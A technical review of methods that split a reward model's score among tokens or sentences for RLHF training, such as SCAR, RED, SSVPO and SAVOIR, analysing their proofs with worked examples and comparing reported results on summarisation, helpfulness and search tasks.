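Koo and colleagues first set $w_1$ to 0.8 by hand. They then look for better weights with Bayesian optimisation, a way of tuning settings when each test takes a lot of computation. It fits a statistical model to the results so far, uses the model to predict how well untried weights would do and how uncertain each prediction is, and chooses the next weights from those predictions. Of the 25 trials, the first five use weights spread across the possible range, and the other 20 use weights chosen with the statistical model. Each trial trains the policy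 on 80 samples and then measures the average reward model score on validation prompts. After the search, they train a new policy with the best weights.

This search judges the weights by the scores of complete responses, so it could reject weights that make the policy worse. However, 80 samples leave little time for any harm to show. The trials also aren't directly comparable, because whenever one gets the best score so far, the next starts from its policy. A later trial can therefore do well with poor weights because it started from a better policy. Koo and colleagues acknowledge that their number of trials doesn't guarantee convergence.

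### The total stays the same

Cao and colleagues' proof that SCAR preserves the best policy is short. Subtracting the sparse reward from SCAR's reward leaves the extra reward at each token,

$$F_t = \alpha\, R^{\text{shap}}_t - \alpha\,\mathbb{1}[t=T]\; r(x,y).$$

Over a whole response, the first term adds up to α times the sum of the shares, which is α·r(x, y) by efficiency. The second term subtracts the same amount, so every complete response has the same total under both rewards. Every policy therefore has the same average total under both, and a policy that maximises one also maximises the other.

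The algebra is right as long as the shares add up to r(x, y). If the software subtracts the score of an all-blank response, b(x, n), the shares add up to r(x, y) − b(x, n) instead, so the total changes by −α·b(x, n) and can depend on length. Koo and colleagues' reward avoids this problem because its softmax weights always add up to 1, which makes the total r(x, y) whatever the baseline.

Cao and colleagues set out to prove something stronger. They invoke a 1999 theorem by Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell, which says that an extra reward leaves the optimal policies unchanged if it has the form

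$$F(s,a,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

Here, s is the state before action a, s′ is the state after it, and γ is the discount factor, which is 1 in SCAR. The potential Φ can be any function of the state. For a language model, the state is the prompt and the text so far.

With γ at 1, the extra rewards from state s to the end of the response add up to Φ(end) − Φ(s), because the terms in between cancel. If Φ is zero for every finished response, the return-to-go at s changes by −Φ(s) no matter what the policy writes next. The expected return of every possible next token shifts by the same amount, so the tokens' ranking doesn't change at any step.

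SCAR's extra reward doesn't have this form. At the first of several pieces it equals αφ₁, and φ₁ depends on the pieces that follow. A potential can't depend on them, because the policy hasn't written them yet. Cao and colleagues say they need to show that the extra reward is a difference of potentials, but they show only that the totals match. In their conclusion, they still attribute the result to potential-based reward shaping, which means adding rewards of this form. In the abstract they submitted to the machine learning conference ICLR 2026, which rejected the paper, they also claimed that SCAR preserves the optimal policy.

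Koo and colleagues propose the running sum of the attributions up to the current token as a potential. But they compute those attributions from the complete response, so the running sum isn't a function of the text so far alone. Their proof also uses the raw attributions, whereas the policy receives the softmax outputs.

### When the better continuation earns less

Equal totals aren't enough to keep the goal the same, because PPO credits a token only with the rewards from that token onwards. Leaving out earlier rewards is normally safe because a choice can't affect a reward that came before it. But SCAR calculates the first piece's Shapley share after the response is complete, so the second piece can raise or lower it.

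A two-token response can show the effect. Suppose the first token is fixed and scores nothing alone, so v(1) = 0. The policy can choose b or c as the second token. Token b is useful only together with the first token, so v(2) = 0 and v(12) = 1. Token c is worth 0.8 with or without the first token, so v(2) = v(12) = 0.8. The first and second tokens get shares of 0.5 and 0.5 if the policy writes b, and 0 and 0.8 if it writes c.

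The response with b scores 1, and the response with c scores 0.8. But at the second token, the return-to-go with α = 1 is 0.5 for b and 0.8 for c, because the other half of the score for the response with b went to the first token, and the update for the second token doesn't count it. With mixing, the return-to-go is 1 − 0.5α for b and stays at 0.8 for c, so b has the higher return-to-go only when α is below 0.4.

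| α | Return-to-go for b | Return-to-go for c | Token favoured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 0.8 | b |
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.8 | neither |
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.8 | c |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.8 | c |

Both values that Cao and colleagues use, 0.8 and 1.0, would favour c. The critic doesn't help, because it predicts before the policy chooses, so PPO subtracts the same number from both returns. Koo and colleagues' softmax reduces the problem by evening out the shares. Their reward would favour b when $w_1$ is below about 0.79, but their hand-picked value of 0.8 is slightly above that.

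In general, leaving out the KL penalty, SCAR's return-to-go at token t is

$$G_t = r(x,y) - \alpha \sum_{i:\; t_i < t} \phi_i .$$

Training should optimize the policy for the first term only. The second term rewards text that lowers the shares of earlier text and penalizes text that raises them, so it discourages the policy from building on what it has already written. For example, if a definition early in an answer becomes useful only because a later step applies it, that step raises the definition's share, and the second term penalizes it.

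The same term can encourage repetition. Suppose the first sentence makes a point worth 1, and the policy can either repeat that point or add a new one worth 0.3. Repeating it leaves the score at 1 and gives each sentence 0.5. Adding the new point raises the score to 1.3 and gives the sentences 1 and 0.3. With α = 1, the second sentence therefore earns more for repeating. Repeating also cuts the first sentence's share from 1 to 0.5, but the policy has already written that sentence, so the loss doesn't count against the decision to repeat. The new point earns more only if α is below 0.6.

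Crediting every token with the total reward for the response would extend Cao and colleagues' proof to the updates as well as the goal. But each token would then get the same credit as under the sparse reward, so splitting the score would achieve nothing. The shares affect training only through the return-to-go, which the proof doesn't cover.

How much harm this does depends on the text. If each piece adds a fixed amount to the score regardless of the other pieces, its share doesn't depend on later text, so the shares come from a potential and SCAR has the guarantee it claims. Film reviews are probably close to this case, since "moving" sounds favourable in most contexts. An explanation whose steps depend on one another is much further from it. SCAR raised rewards in all three of Cao and colleagues' tasks, so the bias didn't prevent improvement there, but higher rewards don't show that the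 updates were moving the model toward the best policy. Training with several values of α would test this directly. The bias would also disappear if each piece were credited with the score it adds to the text before it, because that credit never depends on later text.

### Rescaling GRPO's advantage

Nath and colleagues start from GRPO's advantage for the whole response, Â. Each token takes the value of the phrase or sentence that contains it. They then divide these token values by their sum and set

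$$A_t = T \cdot \frac{\phi_t}{\sum_k \phi_k} \cdot \hat A .$$

Multiplying by T, the number of tokens, keeps the average advantage at Â for a response of any length, as in GRPO, while individual tokens get different advantages. Without this factor, the average would be Â/T, and long responses would get weaker updates.

In the search task, only the phrases of the query have values. Taken literally, the formula therefore gives every reasoning token before the query an advantage of zero. If T counts those tokens too, a 10-token query after 90 tokens of reasoning has an average advantage of 10Â per token. That might be one reason the reasoning shrank less in their runs than under GRPO.

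The formula has a more serious problem when Â is negative, because it reverses the sign of each token's share. Suppose a response has two tokens, a helpful one with a share of 1.2 and a harmful one with a share of −0.2. If the response beat its group and Â is 1, the advantages are 2.4 and −0.4, which is sensible. If other responses did better and Â is −1, the advantages are −2.4 and +0.4, so training makes the helpful token less likely and the harmful one more likely.

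This happens because a share compares the text with and without a token, while Â compares the whole response with the rest of its group. When the response is below average, multiplying the two puts most of the blame on the token that contributed most. This is true even when all the shares are positive. For example, shares of 0.9 and 0.1 with Â = −1 give advantages of −1.8 and −0.2. A token with a larger normalised share gets a larger advantage only when Â is positive, although Nath and colleagues write that it always does. Â is negative for at least one response in any group whose scores aren't all equal.

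Dividing by the sum of the shares inflates them when the sum is close to zero and reverses their signs when it is negative. Under Nath and colleagues' adjacent-segment rule, this can happen even when the query has a positive score. In an extreme case, the middle of three phrases scores 1 alone, the outer two each score 0 alone, and every run of two or three phrases scores 0.2. The middle phrase's share is 0.467 and each outer phrase's is −0.267, so the sum is −0.067. Division turns these shares into −7 for the middle phrase and 4 for each outer phrase. With one token per phrase and Â = 1, the useful middle phrase gets an advantage of −21 and the harmful outer phrases get +12 each.

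Nath and colleagues also test two variants. One limits each advantage to two standard deviations of the group's advantages, which means ±2 once GRPO has divided by the standard deviation. The other replaces the shares with their ranks, starting from 0 for the lowest. For the tokens with shares of 1.2 and −0.2, the results are:

| Method | Helpful, Â = 1 | Harmful, Â = 1 | Helpful, Â = −1 | Harmful, Â = −1 |
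|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Proportional shares | 2.4 | −0.4 | −2.4 | 0.4 |
| Proportional, with limit | 2 | −0.4 | −2 | 0.4 |
| Ranks | 2 | 0 | −2 | 0 |

The limit prevents huge advantages but doesn't correct a wrong sign. It also changes the average, from −1 to −0.8 in the last case, although Nath and colleagues write that both variants preserve it. Ranks can't be negative, so the rank variant never rewards the harmful token when Â is negative. But it still assigns the blame to the helpful token, and it doesn't penalise the harmful one in a good response. The pseudocode for the main method has no step that prevents sign reversals, though an implementation could add one.

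### Same average, different direction

Nath and colleagues write that their rescaling keeps the guarantees of potential-based shaping, but their proof shows only that the average advantage within each response stays the same. This doesn't ensure that training moves towards better responses, even when every share is positive.

Suppose the policy chooses between X and Y as its first token, each half the time. X always adds 1 to the score, and the token after it adds 2 or 0 with equal probability, so responses with X score 3 or 1 and average 2. Responses with Y always score 1.8, split equally between two tokens. X is the better choice. The overall average is 1.9, so GRPO gives X an average advantage of 0.1 and Y an advantage of −0.1. (Dividing by the standard deviation would scale all these numbers equally.)

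Rescaling reverses the preference. When the second token is good, the response with X scores 3 and its advantage is 1.1. X has a third of the credit, so it gets 2 × ⅓ × 1.1 = 0.73. When the second token is bad, the response scores 1 and its advantage is −0.9. X has all the credit, so it gets −1.8. The average for X is −0.53, while Y still gets −0.1. Training therefore moves towards Y, because X's share of the credit is larger when the advantage is negative.

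Li, Lee and Bareinboim (2026) write in *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* that existing methods often fail to divide credit properly between an agent's skill and the randomness of its environment. A language model's environment adds no randomness, since each new state is just the old text plus the chosen token. But the policy's later choices are still random after an early token is chosen, and here that randomness distorts the early token's credit.

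The source of an update's sign matters as much as how the method divides the update. *Not All Tokens Deserve Equal Credit* (2026), a paper on long mathematical reasoning, warns that the tokens whose probabilities shift most when a model is given the outcome don't reliably show which way to update. Its method keeps the advantages computed by checking the answer and changes how much credit each token receives.

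For Shapley values, a simple repair is to add the shares to the advantage instead of multiplying:

$$A_t = \hat A + k\,(\phi_t - \bar\phi),$$

where $\bar\phi$ is the average share in the response and k is a positive number that the developer chooses. The average is still Â, and a token with a larger share always gets a larger advantage. With k = 1 and Â = −1, the shares of 1.2 and −0.2 give advantages of −0.3 and −1.7, so the harmful token takes most of the blame. In the choice between X and Y, this formula gives X an average of 0.1 and Y −0.1, as GRPO does.

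It isn't a complete solution, because the shares still depend on later text. Suppose the policy chooses equally often between b and c in the earlier example, so their advantages are 0.1 and −0.1. As the second token, b then gets 0.1 and c gets −0.1 + 0.4k, so the worse token, c, gets the higher value once k exceeds 0.5. Nath and colleagues' own formula gets this case right, giving 0.1 to b and −0.2 to c.

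## Should credit follow the order in which the text was written?

The Shapley value averages over every order in which the pieces of a response could be added, so the last sentence comes before the first in half of the orders. A language model writes in only one order, and each token can influence only the tokens after it.

### Keeping only some of the orders

Christopher Frye, Colin Rowat and Ilya Feige adapted the Shapley value to such cases in *Asymmetric Shapley values*. They replace the equal weights on the n! orders with any set of probabilities w:

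$$\phi_i^{(w)} = \sum_{\pi} w(\pi)\,\big[\, v(P_i^{\pi} \cup \{i\}) - v(P_i^{\pi}) \,\big],$$

where $P_i^{\pi}$ is the set of players ahead of i in order π. The rule keeps efficiency, additivity and the null player property but drops symmetry. Frye and colleagues want this freedom for cases where one input causes another. If the first input completely determines the second and vice versa, both carry the same information, and symmetry forces them to share the credit equally. The asymmetric rule can give all of it to the cause.

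They write that only rules of this form satisfy the three remaining axioms, but with two players, a weight of 2 on one order and −1 on the other also satisfies all three. We can exclude such weights by also requiring that no share be negative in a game where adding a player never lowers the score.

The probabilities assigned to different orders can reflect partial knowledge about causes. In a model that predicts income from census data, Frye and colleagues put age, sex, race and native country ahead of eight features that these might influence, such as education and marital status. Only one in 495 of the possible orders meets this constraint. Sex has a fairly small ordinary Shapley value but the largest asymmetric one, because it helps to predict several of the later features.

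If inputs must be added in strict time order, only one ordering remains. Frye and colleagues tested this on a model that detects epileptic seizures from 178 successive readings of brain activity. The asymmetric credit falls by a factor of about 100 after the first 25 readings, because later readings add little information to the earlier ones. Ordinary Shapley values spread the credit over the whole recording.

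A developer could also fix only part of the written order, by keeping the paragraphs in sequence and averaging over the orders of the sentences inside each one. Each paragraph's total credit would then be the amount it adds to the score of the paragraphs before it. *shapr* (2025) describes software that handles partial orders of this kind for a model's input features.

### Credit for each appended token

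If only the written order counts, a token's credit is the change in score when the policy appends it. In the "I like apples" example, the words get 0.3, 0.6 and 1.2, compared with Shapley values of 0.317, 0.617 and 1.167. (The Owen values for one grouping of these words are also 0.3, 0.6 and 1.2, but that is a coincidence.)

Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *RED*, brought this rule to RLHF six months before SCAR. They set the reward for token t to

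$$\tilde r_t = r(x, y_{\le t}) - r(x, y_{<t}).$$

A reward model is usually a language model with an extra layer that converts its internal state at the last token into a score. The model processes text from left to right, so applying the extra layer at every token scores every prefix in one forward pass. An earlier version of the paper, *Redistributing Token-Level Rewards from Sequence-Level Feedback*, uses the example of a question about whether Walt Disney created Mickey Mouse. The answer scores 0.80, and its first word, "Yes", gets 0.40.

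RED's token rewards add up to r(x, y) − r(x, ∅). The second term depends only on the prompt, so it can't favour long or short responses. The return-to-go at token t is r(x, y) − r(x, y₍<t₎). The policy can no longer change the subtracted score, so RED avoids SCAR's problem of sometimes giving the worse continuation a higher return. Prefix scores are also a valid potential for reward shaping, so RED is guaranteed to leave the optimal policy unchanged. SCAR claims this guarantee but doesn't have it.

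If the update uses the full return-to-go, prefix credit only subtracts a number that the next token can't affect. This can make updates less noisy, as a critic does, but it doesn't change the average update. In practice PPO often gives distant rewards less influence, so the timing of the rewards also has some effect.

Like SCAR, RED relies on a reward model's scores for incomplete text. If the reward model takes a point off any answer that stops mid-sentence, the token that completes the sentence gets an extra point.

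Li, Li and colleagues tested RED on question answering (the Nectar dataset) and on summaries of Reddit posts (TL;DR). GPT-4 compared each trained model's responses with those of the same model before reinforcement learning. The last two columns give the trained model's win rate minus its loss rate, in percentage points.

| Task | Base model | Reward score, PPO | Reward score, RED | GPT-4 margin, PPO | GPT-4 margin, RED |
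|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nectar | LLaMA | 1.455 | 3.475 | 2.0 | 39.0 |
| Nectar | LLaMA3 | 3.965 | 5.625 | 12.5 | 13.0 |
| Nectar | Qwen2.5 | 4.155 | 4.504 | 6.5 | 5.0 |
| TL;DR | LLaMA | 0.218 | 0.222 | 15.0 | 33.0 |
| TL;DR | LLaMA3 | 1.883 | 1.986 | 59.5 | 57.0 |
| TL;DR | Qwen2.5 | 0.623 | 1.668 | 31.0 | 44.0 |

RED raised the reward score in all six comparisons, but its margin in GPT-4's evaluations rose clearly in only three and barely changed in the others. On Nectar, LLaMA3's reward score rose by 1.66 points and its margin in GPT-4's evaluations by half a percentage point.

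In another test, Li, Li and colleagues added random noise to the token rewards and adjusted the final reward to keep the total the same. Even when the noise was as large as the normal variation among a response's token rewards, RED still beat the sparse reward. This suggests that RED can withstand random errors in the token rewards, and that much of its gain doesn't depend on giving each token the right credit.

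### When prefix credit is the advantage

Suppose the value of a prefix is $V(y_{\le t})$, the average final score if the policy continues from there, rather than the reward model's score for the unfinished text. This is the resampling that Cao and colleagues call ideal, applied only to prefixes.

Reinforcement learning defines a token's advantage as the expected return after choosing it minus the expected return before. Leaving out the KL penalty, the policy gets no reward until the end, and choosing a token always has the same result, the old text plus that token. The expected return after choosing $y_t$ is therefore $V(y_{\le t})$, and

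$$A_t = V(y_{\le t}) - V(y_{<t}).$$

This is exactly the left-to-right credit.

In the mushroom example, the policy's average score is 1.2 before it writes anything, 2 after "Not", and still 2 after "Not safe". Credit in writing order is therefore 0.8 for "Not" and 0 for "safe". The Shapley values for the same v were 0.9 and −0.1. The negative credit for "safe" comes from the order in which "safe" is placed first and the policy fills in the word before it, which never happens when the policy writes from left to right.

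Averaging over all orders has an advantage when v scores only the text as it stands. If a definition is useless until a later sentence applies it, RED's rule gives the later sentence the whole point, while Shapley values split the point equally between the two. But the definition also gets credit under the written order if v is the average final score over the ways the policy might continue. Suppose that average is 0.3 before the definition and 0.9 after it, because the policy usually goes on to apply it. The definition then gets 0.6, and applying it gets 0.1 for raising the score to 1. This credit depends on what the policy tends to write next, not on what it wrote in this response. The written order also gives no credit to a sentence that repeats an earlier point, whereas Shapley values give it half.

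The difficulty is estimating V, which *VinePPO* (2024) does by sampling. As *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) explains, VinePPO splits a solution into steps, has the policy write several new continuations from before and after each step, and takes the difference between the two average rewards. If half of the continuations succeed, the average of nine has a standard deviation of 0.17, and the difference between two such averages has a standard deviation of 0.24. That is too noisy to detect a step that raises the chance of success by 0.05. Reducing the standard deviation of the difference to 0.05 takes 200 continuations from each point.

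Bao, Ip and colleagues (2026) make a similar objection in *SPRM*, where they train models to grade the steps of mathematical solutions. They point out that errors in two neighbouring prefix values can easily reverse the sign of a small difference between them. They therefore use a continuous relative of the Shapley value that Robert Aumann and Shapley developed. It represents each step as a list of numbers, moves all the steps together from an empty baseline to their real values, and adds up each step's effect along the way.

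Graders trained on these labels reached an F1 score of 50.2 on ProcessBench, a test of finding the first mistake in a solution, compared with 35.5 for graders trained on labels from prefix differences. But the version that scored 50.2 also treats the question as a player, and without that the score is 36.1. The comparison is therefore weak evidence against following the written order.

### Reordering the steps of a solution

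*SSVPO* (Sequential Shapley Value Policy Optimization; Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) credits the steps of a mathematical solution and still uses sequences, but considers more than one. It uses a Markov decision process (MDP), which describes a task by its states, the actions available in each state and the rewards. In ordinary text generation, every action adds a token at the end. The paper's "insertion MDP" instead arranges the steps into alternative chains, and a step's Sequential Shapley value measures its marginal contribution across those chains.

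SSVPO changes the order of the text itself, whereas in SCAR the sentences may join a coalition in any order but always keep their original positions in the text. Reordering makes sense for two independent calculations, which a student could do in either order. It makes less sense when one step uses the result of another, because in the reversed chain a number appears before the step that derives it.

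Li, Cao and colleagues also use the values to find steps with zero credit, which lets them shorten the reasoning. But a value of zero doesn't prove that a step is useless, because a step that helps in some orders and hurts equally in others also averages zero.

Across seven benchmarks, SSVPO beat three methods that use only the final outcome, including GRPO, and two that assign credit within the response, VinePPO and *Segment Policy Optimization* (Guo, Xu and colleagues). The latter works with segments because token-level critics are inaccurate and whole-response rewards are imprecise. SSVPO's largest gains over unmodified methods were 11.6% in accuracy and 1.6 times in reasoning efficiency, with up to 18.1% fewer tokens.

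### Dialogues that continue from a subset

*SAVOIR* (Feng, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) averages over all orders, but computes v from simulated continuations of the conversation. The policy takes part in SOTOPIA, a set of role-played conversations, such as negotiations, in which each participant has a private goal. The players are the policy's own utterances. To compute v(S), *SAVOIR* rebuilds the conversation from the utterances in S and the partner's reply to each one. The policy and a partner model then finish this conversation twice, and v(S) is the average score. KernelSHAP estimates the Shapley values from at most 200 coalitions.

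In Feng and colleagues' worked example, one person wants to finish a video game and the other wants help with a speech. Conversations that start from nothing average 5.0, and those that start from the full history average 8.0. The four utterances get 0.4, 0.8, 1.5 and 0.3, which add up to the difference of 3.0, as efficiency requires. The largest share goes to a specific offer to finish in five minutes and then write an outline. Feng and colleagues then rescale the shares so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 10, which gives 0.83, 4.17, 10 and 0. The closing remark now gets nothing even though it helped. A conversation that went badly would also produce scores from 0 to 10, so the scores no longer show how well the conversation went.

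Feng and colleagues train a new reward model to predict these numbers from the conversation so far and the next utterance, then train the policy on the predictions instead of the numbers themselves. The reward model's input doesn't include later utterances, so its reward can't depend on them. In that respect, SAVOIR's training signal is closer to prefix credit than its formula suggests.

SAVOIR scored 7.18 out of 10 for achieving its goals on 14 hard scenarios with GPT-4o as the partner. Sotopia-RL, an earlier method in which a language model assigns the credit, scored 6.68. Rewarding each utterance with v({i}), the value of a conversation that starts from that utterance alone, scored 6.89.

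Feng and colleagues attribute part of the gain to Shapley values because a version without the simulated futures scored 6.96. They say this version sets v(S) to the actual conversation's final score for every S. Taken literally, that gives every utterance the same share, because no utterance changes v. The score would then be evidence that equal credit beats Sotopia-RL's credit, not that Shapley values divide credit well.

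### Separating skill from luck

Li, Lee and Bareinboim ask how much the outcome would have changed if an agent had acted differently but had the same luck. The players are the agent's actions. For each coalition, they replay the episode with the coalition's actions replaced by new choices from a baseline policy. Wherever the replay matches the original episode, it reuses the recorded actions and random events. Wherever it departs, the policy chooses again and the environment draws new random events. The coalition's value is the actual return minus the replay's return, and each action's credit is its Shapley value in this game. Removing an action therefore means replacing it, which can change everything after it.

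A two-step version of the SkillLuck test shows how this works. The agent first chooses between a task and a lottery. In the task, it receives 1 for the right last action and 0 for the wrong one. In the lottery, it immediately receives 1 or 0 with equal probability, and its last action has no effect. The agent and the baseline both choose at random.

Suppose the agent chooses the task and gets it right. Redrawing only the first action lowers the average return from 1 to 0.75, redrawing only the last lowers it to 0.5, and redrawing both also lowers it to 0.5. The coalition values are therefore 0.25, 0.5 and 0.5, and the Shapley values follow:

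| What happened | Credit for the first action | Credit for the last action |
|---|---|---|
| Task, right action | 0.125 | 0.375 |
| Lottery, win | 0.25 | 0 |
| Lottery, loss | −0.25 | 0 |

The last action in the lottery gets no credit, even after a win. Luck does affect the credit for entering the lottery, which after a win is twice the credit for choosing the task, but the effects of wins and losses cancel on average.

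Li, Lee and Bareinboim state that using these credits as rewards preserves the optimal policy. The average total credit is the policy's average return minus the baseline's. If the baseline is fixed, its average return is constant, so the best policy stays the same. But in training, they use the current policy as its own baseline. The average total credit is then zero for every policy, so it can't be used to identify the best one.

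Even so, no action gets credit of the wrong sign on average. With the current policy as the baseline, an action's average credit is its advantage multiplied by the probability, averaged over the orders, that the replay reaches the same state. For the correct last action in the task, the advantage is 0.5 and this probability is 0.75, which gives the 0.375 in the table. The average update therefore differs from the ordinary one, contrary to the paper's lemma.

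In the full SkillLuck test, which has 100 steps, several existing methods matched or beat theirs when the rewards had no added noise. With noise, theirs did best and ordinary PPO failed. A second test, Combinatorial Lock, requires a long run of correct actions, and every step offers a shortcut that gives less than half the final reward. Each run began with one perfect episode in memory. Only their method worked beyond 10 steps, and it needed a replay scheme that revisits the parts of episodes with the most credit. It also simulated 16 extra episodes for each real one, so it needed fewer real episodes but not less simulation overall.

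A third test, DoorKey, shows how much credit depends on the baseline. The agent must fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal in 13 steps. With random behaviour as the baseline, nearly every step gets similar credit until the door opens, but if the baseline already walks towards the goal, the steps after the door get almost no credit.

These are small artificial worlds, and the benefits may not carry over to a language model writing a response on its own. Li, Lee and Bareinboim list deterministic environments among the cases where their method helps least, and appending a token is deterministic. The factor multiplying the advantage also becomes very small for text. The replay reproduces the same text only if every redrawn earlier token is unchanged. If that never happens, token t keeps its advantage only in the orders that place it ahead of every token that precedes it in the text, which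 is one order in t. The 200th token would then get, on average, a 200th of its advantage.

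## What happened when language models were trained this way?

Cao and colleagues, Koo and colleagues, and Nath and colleagues all reported better results from splitting the score than from giving one score to the whole response. But their evidence varies in strength, and Cao's and Koo's groups ranked the methods in opposite orders using the same helpfulness data.

### SCAR on three tasks

Cao and colleagues trained policies for three tasks with PPO. GPT-2 small continued film reviews from their first four to eight tokens. Pythia-1B summarised Reddit posts from the TL;DR dataset, which has about 116,000 training examples. OpenLLaMA-7B answered requests from Anthropic's helpfulness data, which contains 43,000 prompts with ranked responses. The rewards came from a sentiment classifier for the reviews, a 1B-parameter reward model for the summaries and an existing 3B-parameter reward model for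 the answers.

They compared SCAR with the sparse reward and two other ways of spreading the score. One divides it evenly among all the tokens. The other divides it according to the reward model's attention weights. Chan, Sun and colleagues (2024) proposed this second method in *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* because obtaining the weights takes no extra computation. The table gives the average reward score on test prompts and the standard deviation over five random seeds. Shuyuan Zhang reprints these results in the later document.

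| Task | Sparse | Even split | Attention | SCAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 6.86 ± 0.86 | 7.73 ± 0.02 | 8.48 ± 1.60 | 9.27 ± 0.00 |
| Summaries | 1.60 ± 0.11 | 1.68 ± 0.02 | 2.85 ± 0.21 | 4.35 ± 0.11 |
| Helpfulness | 6.93 ± 0.00 | 6.17 ± 0.00 | 6.59 ± 0.01 | 7.31 ± 0.01 |

SCAR has the highest average on every task, and its reward rose faster during training. The result is clearest for summaries, where the gaps are many times larger than the variation between seeds. On film reviews, SCAR leads attention by only 0.79, and attention's average has a standard error of about 0.7.

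The standard deviations for helpfulness are suspiciously small. If a policy's responses to the same prompt vary by one point, sampling alone would move an average over 2,000 prompts by about 0.02. Five separately trained policies should differ by more than that, but the table shows differences of 0.01 or less. Cao and colleagues don't explain this, so I would not use those figures to judge how much PPO runs vary.

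Other language models also judged the responses. Gemini 2.5 Pro preferred SCAR's summaries to those from the sparse reward in 61.2% of comparisons, and to those from attention in 60.3%. For helpfulness, GPT-4 Turbo preferred SCAR's responses to those from the same two methods in 56.3% and 54.9% of comparisons. With 1,000 comparisons, each percentage has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so these preferences are unlikely to be due to the choice of prompts. The preferences are smaller than the reward scores might suggest, but they are better evidence of quality because the policy didn't train on the judges' opinions.

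### How much does paying the reward earlier explain?

The even split contains no information about which tokens were good and only gives the reward earlier. It achieved 36% of SCAR's gain over the sparse reward on film reviews and 3% on summaries, and it did worse than the sparse reward on helpfulness. Earlier reward alone therefore doesn't seem to explain most of SCAR's gain.

However, the even split is itself biased toward longer responses. Suppose a response with a positive score r can stop at token 50 or continue to token 100 without changing its score. If it stops, the return-to-go at token 50 is r/50. If it continues, the return-to-go at that token is 51r/100, about 25 times as much. The film reviews and summaries are too short for this bias to have much effect, but answers in the helpfulness task can be much longer. That may be why the even split did badly there, and it makes the comparison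 less useful as a test of Shapley values.

A better control would calculate the Shapley shares as usual and then shuffle them among the pieces of each response. This would preserve the total reward and the number and sizes of the individual rewards, but remove the match between rewards and text. Neither Cao and colleagues nor Koo and colleagues report this test. One reason to run it is that RED still beat the sparse reward after heavy noise was added to its token rewards.

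Cao and colleagues used the same PPO settings for every method they compared. This prevented them from tuning SCAR more carefully than the other methods, but a learning rate that suits a dense reward may not suit a sparse one.

### The same helpfulness data, a different ranking

Koo and colleagues also trained a 7B OpenLLaMA model on Anthropic's helpfulness data, with a 3B reward model from the same source as Cao and colleagues'. They started from a version already trained to follow instructions. In a second experiment, they trained Llama 3.2 3B on UltraFeedback, a dataset of responses with AI-generated ratings, using a reward model built from Llama 3.2 1B.

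The table shows average reward scores on test prompts and win rates against the starting policy on AlpacaEval 2, a set of general instructions. GPT-4 Turbo judged the responses, and the win rates are adjusted for its preference for longer ones. MT-Bench tests conversations with several turns and is scored out of ten. "Tuned" means that Koo and colleagues chose the weights by Bayesian optimisation rather than by hand.

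| Reward | Helpfulness score | Helpfulness win rate | UltraFeedback score | UltraFeedback win rate | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 5.40 | – | 4.34 | – | 7.20 |
| Sparse | 5.94 | 48.7% | 4.35 | 57.6% | 7.17 |
| Attention | 6.24 | 51.4% | 4.42 | 61.4% | 7.28 |
| SHAP | 5.91 | 54.0% | 4.46 | 53.8% | 7.81 |
| LIME | 5.86 | 54.4% | 4.46 | 59.2% | 7.28 |
| SHAP, tuned | 5.99 | 55.8% | 4.37 | 60.8% | 7.37 |
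| LIME, tuned | 6.26 | 57.6% | 4.37 | 56.7% | 7.59 |
| SHAP and attention, tuned | 6.47 | 56.9% | 4.48 | 51.1% | 7.71 |
| LIME and attention, tuned | 6.30 | 54.1% | 4.45 | 55.0% | 7.03 |
| SHAP and LIME, tuned | 6.58 | 56.3% | 4.51 | 64.8% | 7.61 |
| All three, tuned | 5.74 | 51.0% | 4.44 | 59.6% | 7.38 |

On the helpfulness reward score, attention ranked highest in Koo and colleagues' study, followed by the sparse reward and SHAP. In Cao and colleagues' study, SCAR ranked highest, followed by the sparse reward and attention. The 0.03 gap between the sparse reward and SHAP is too small to mean much. The attention results are more worrying because both groups tested the same published method, yet it scored 0.30 above the sparse reward in Koo and colleagues' study and 0.34 below it in Cao and colleagues'. SCAR's 0.38 lead over the sparse reward on this task could easily depend on the starting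 policy or some detail of the training code.

The two Shapley methods also differ in ways that could matter, such as Koo and colleagues' use of a softmax, and nobody has compared them in one experiment.

The two studies agree better on the judges' verdicts. In both, GPT-4 Turbo's verdicts on helpfulness favoured the Shapley method over the sparse reward. AlpacaEval has 805 prompts, so each of Koo and colleagues' win rates has a standard error of about 1.8 points, and SHAP's 5.3-point lead over the sparse reward is about two standard errors of the difference. On UltraFeedback, SHAP's win rate is 3.8 points lower than the sparse reward's, although its MT-Bench score is the highest in the table.

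UltraFeedback is also a weak test of the reward score. Training with the sparse reward raised the score by 0.01, and the best mixture raised it by 0.17. Koo and colleagues give no results for repeated training runs, so it's hard to know which of these differences would appear again if training were repeated.

Tuning helped on the helpfulness data, where five of the six mixtures outscored the sparse reward. The combination of SHAP and LIME scored best on both datasets. But the mixture of all three methods scored below the sparse reward on helpfulness, even though setting attention's weight to zero would have left the combination of SHAP and LIME. Koo and colleagues blame the limit of 25 trials, which they did not raise as the number of weights grew. The sparse reward's own settings, such as the KL penalty, received no similar search, so the tuned mixtures had an advantage unrelated to credit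 assignment.

Koo and colleagues also found that dense rewards greatly reduced the critic's prediction error, which they take as a sign of more stable learning. Some of this reduction would occur even if the critic learned nothing new. Suppose its estimate of the total score is wrong by the same amount throughout a response. With a sparse reward, the return-to-go includes the whole score at every token, so the whole error remains. If 80% of the score is instead spread evenly over the tokens, less of it remains to be predicted as the response goes on, and the average squared error falls to 41% of its level with the sparse reward.

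### Search queries and customer summaries

Nath and colleagues mostly avoided learned reward models. Their search task uses NDCG, the ranking score from 0 to 1, as the reward. They trained Qwen2.5 7B on Amazon's ESCI queries and on a task built from H&M purchase histories. Claude Sonnet 3.0 wrote the shoppers' requests for the H&M task. Their comparison includes imitation of good examples and direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from pairs of better and worse responses without reinforcement learning.

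| Training method, 7B model | NDCG on ESCI | NDCG on H&M |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 0.398 | 0.373 |
| DPO | 0.431 | 0.396 |
| GRPO | 0.418 | 0.379 |
| Segment credit, ranks | 0.485 | 0.399 |
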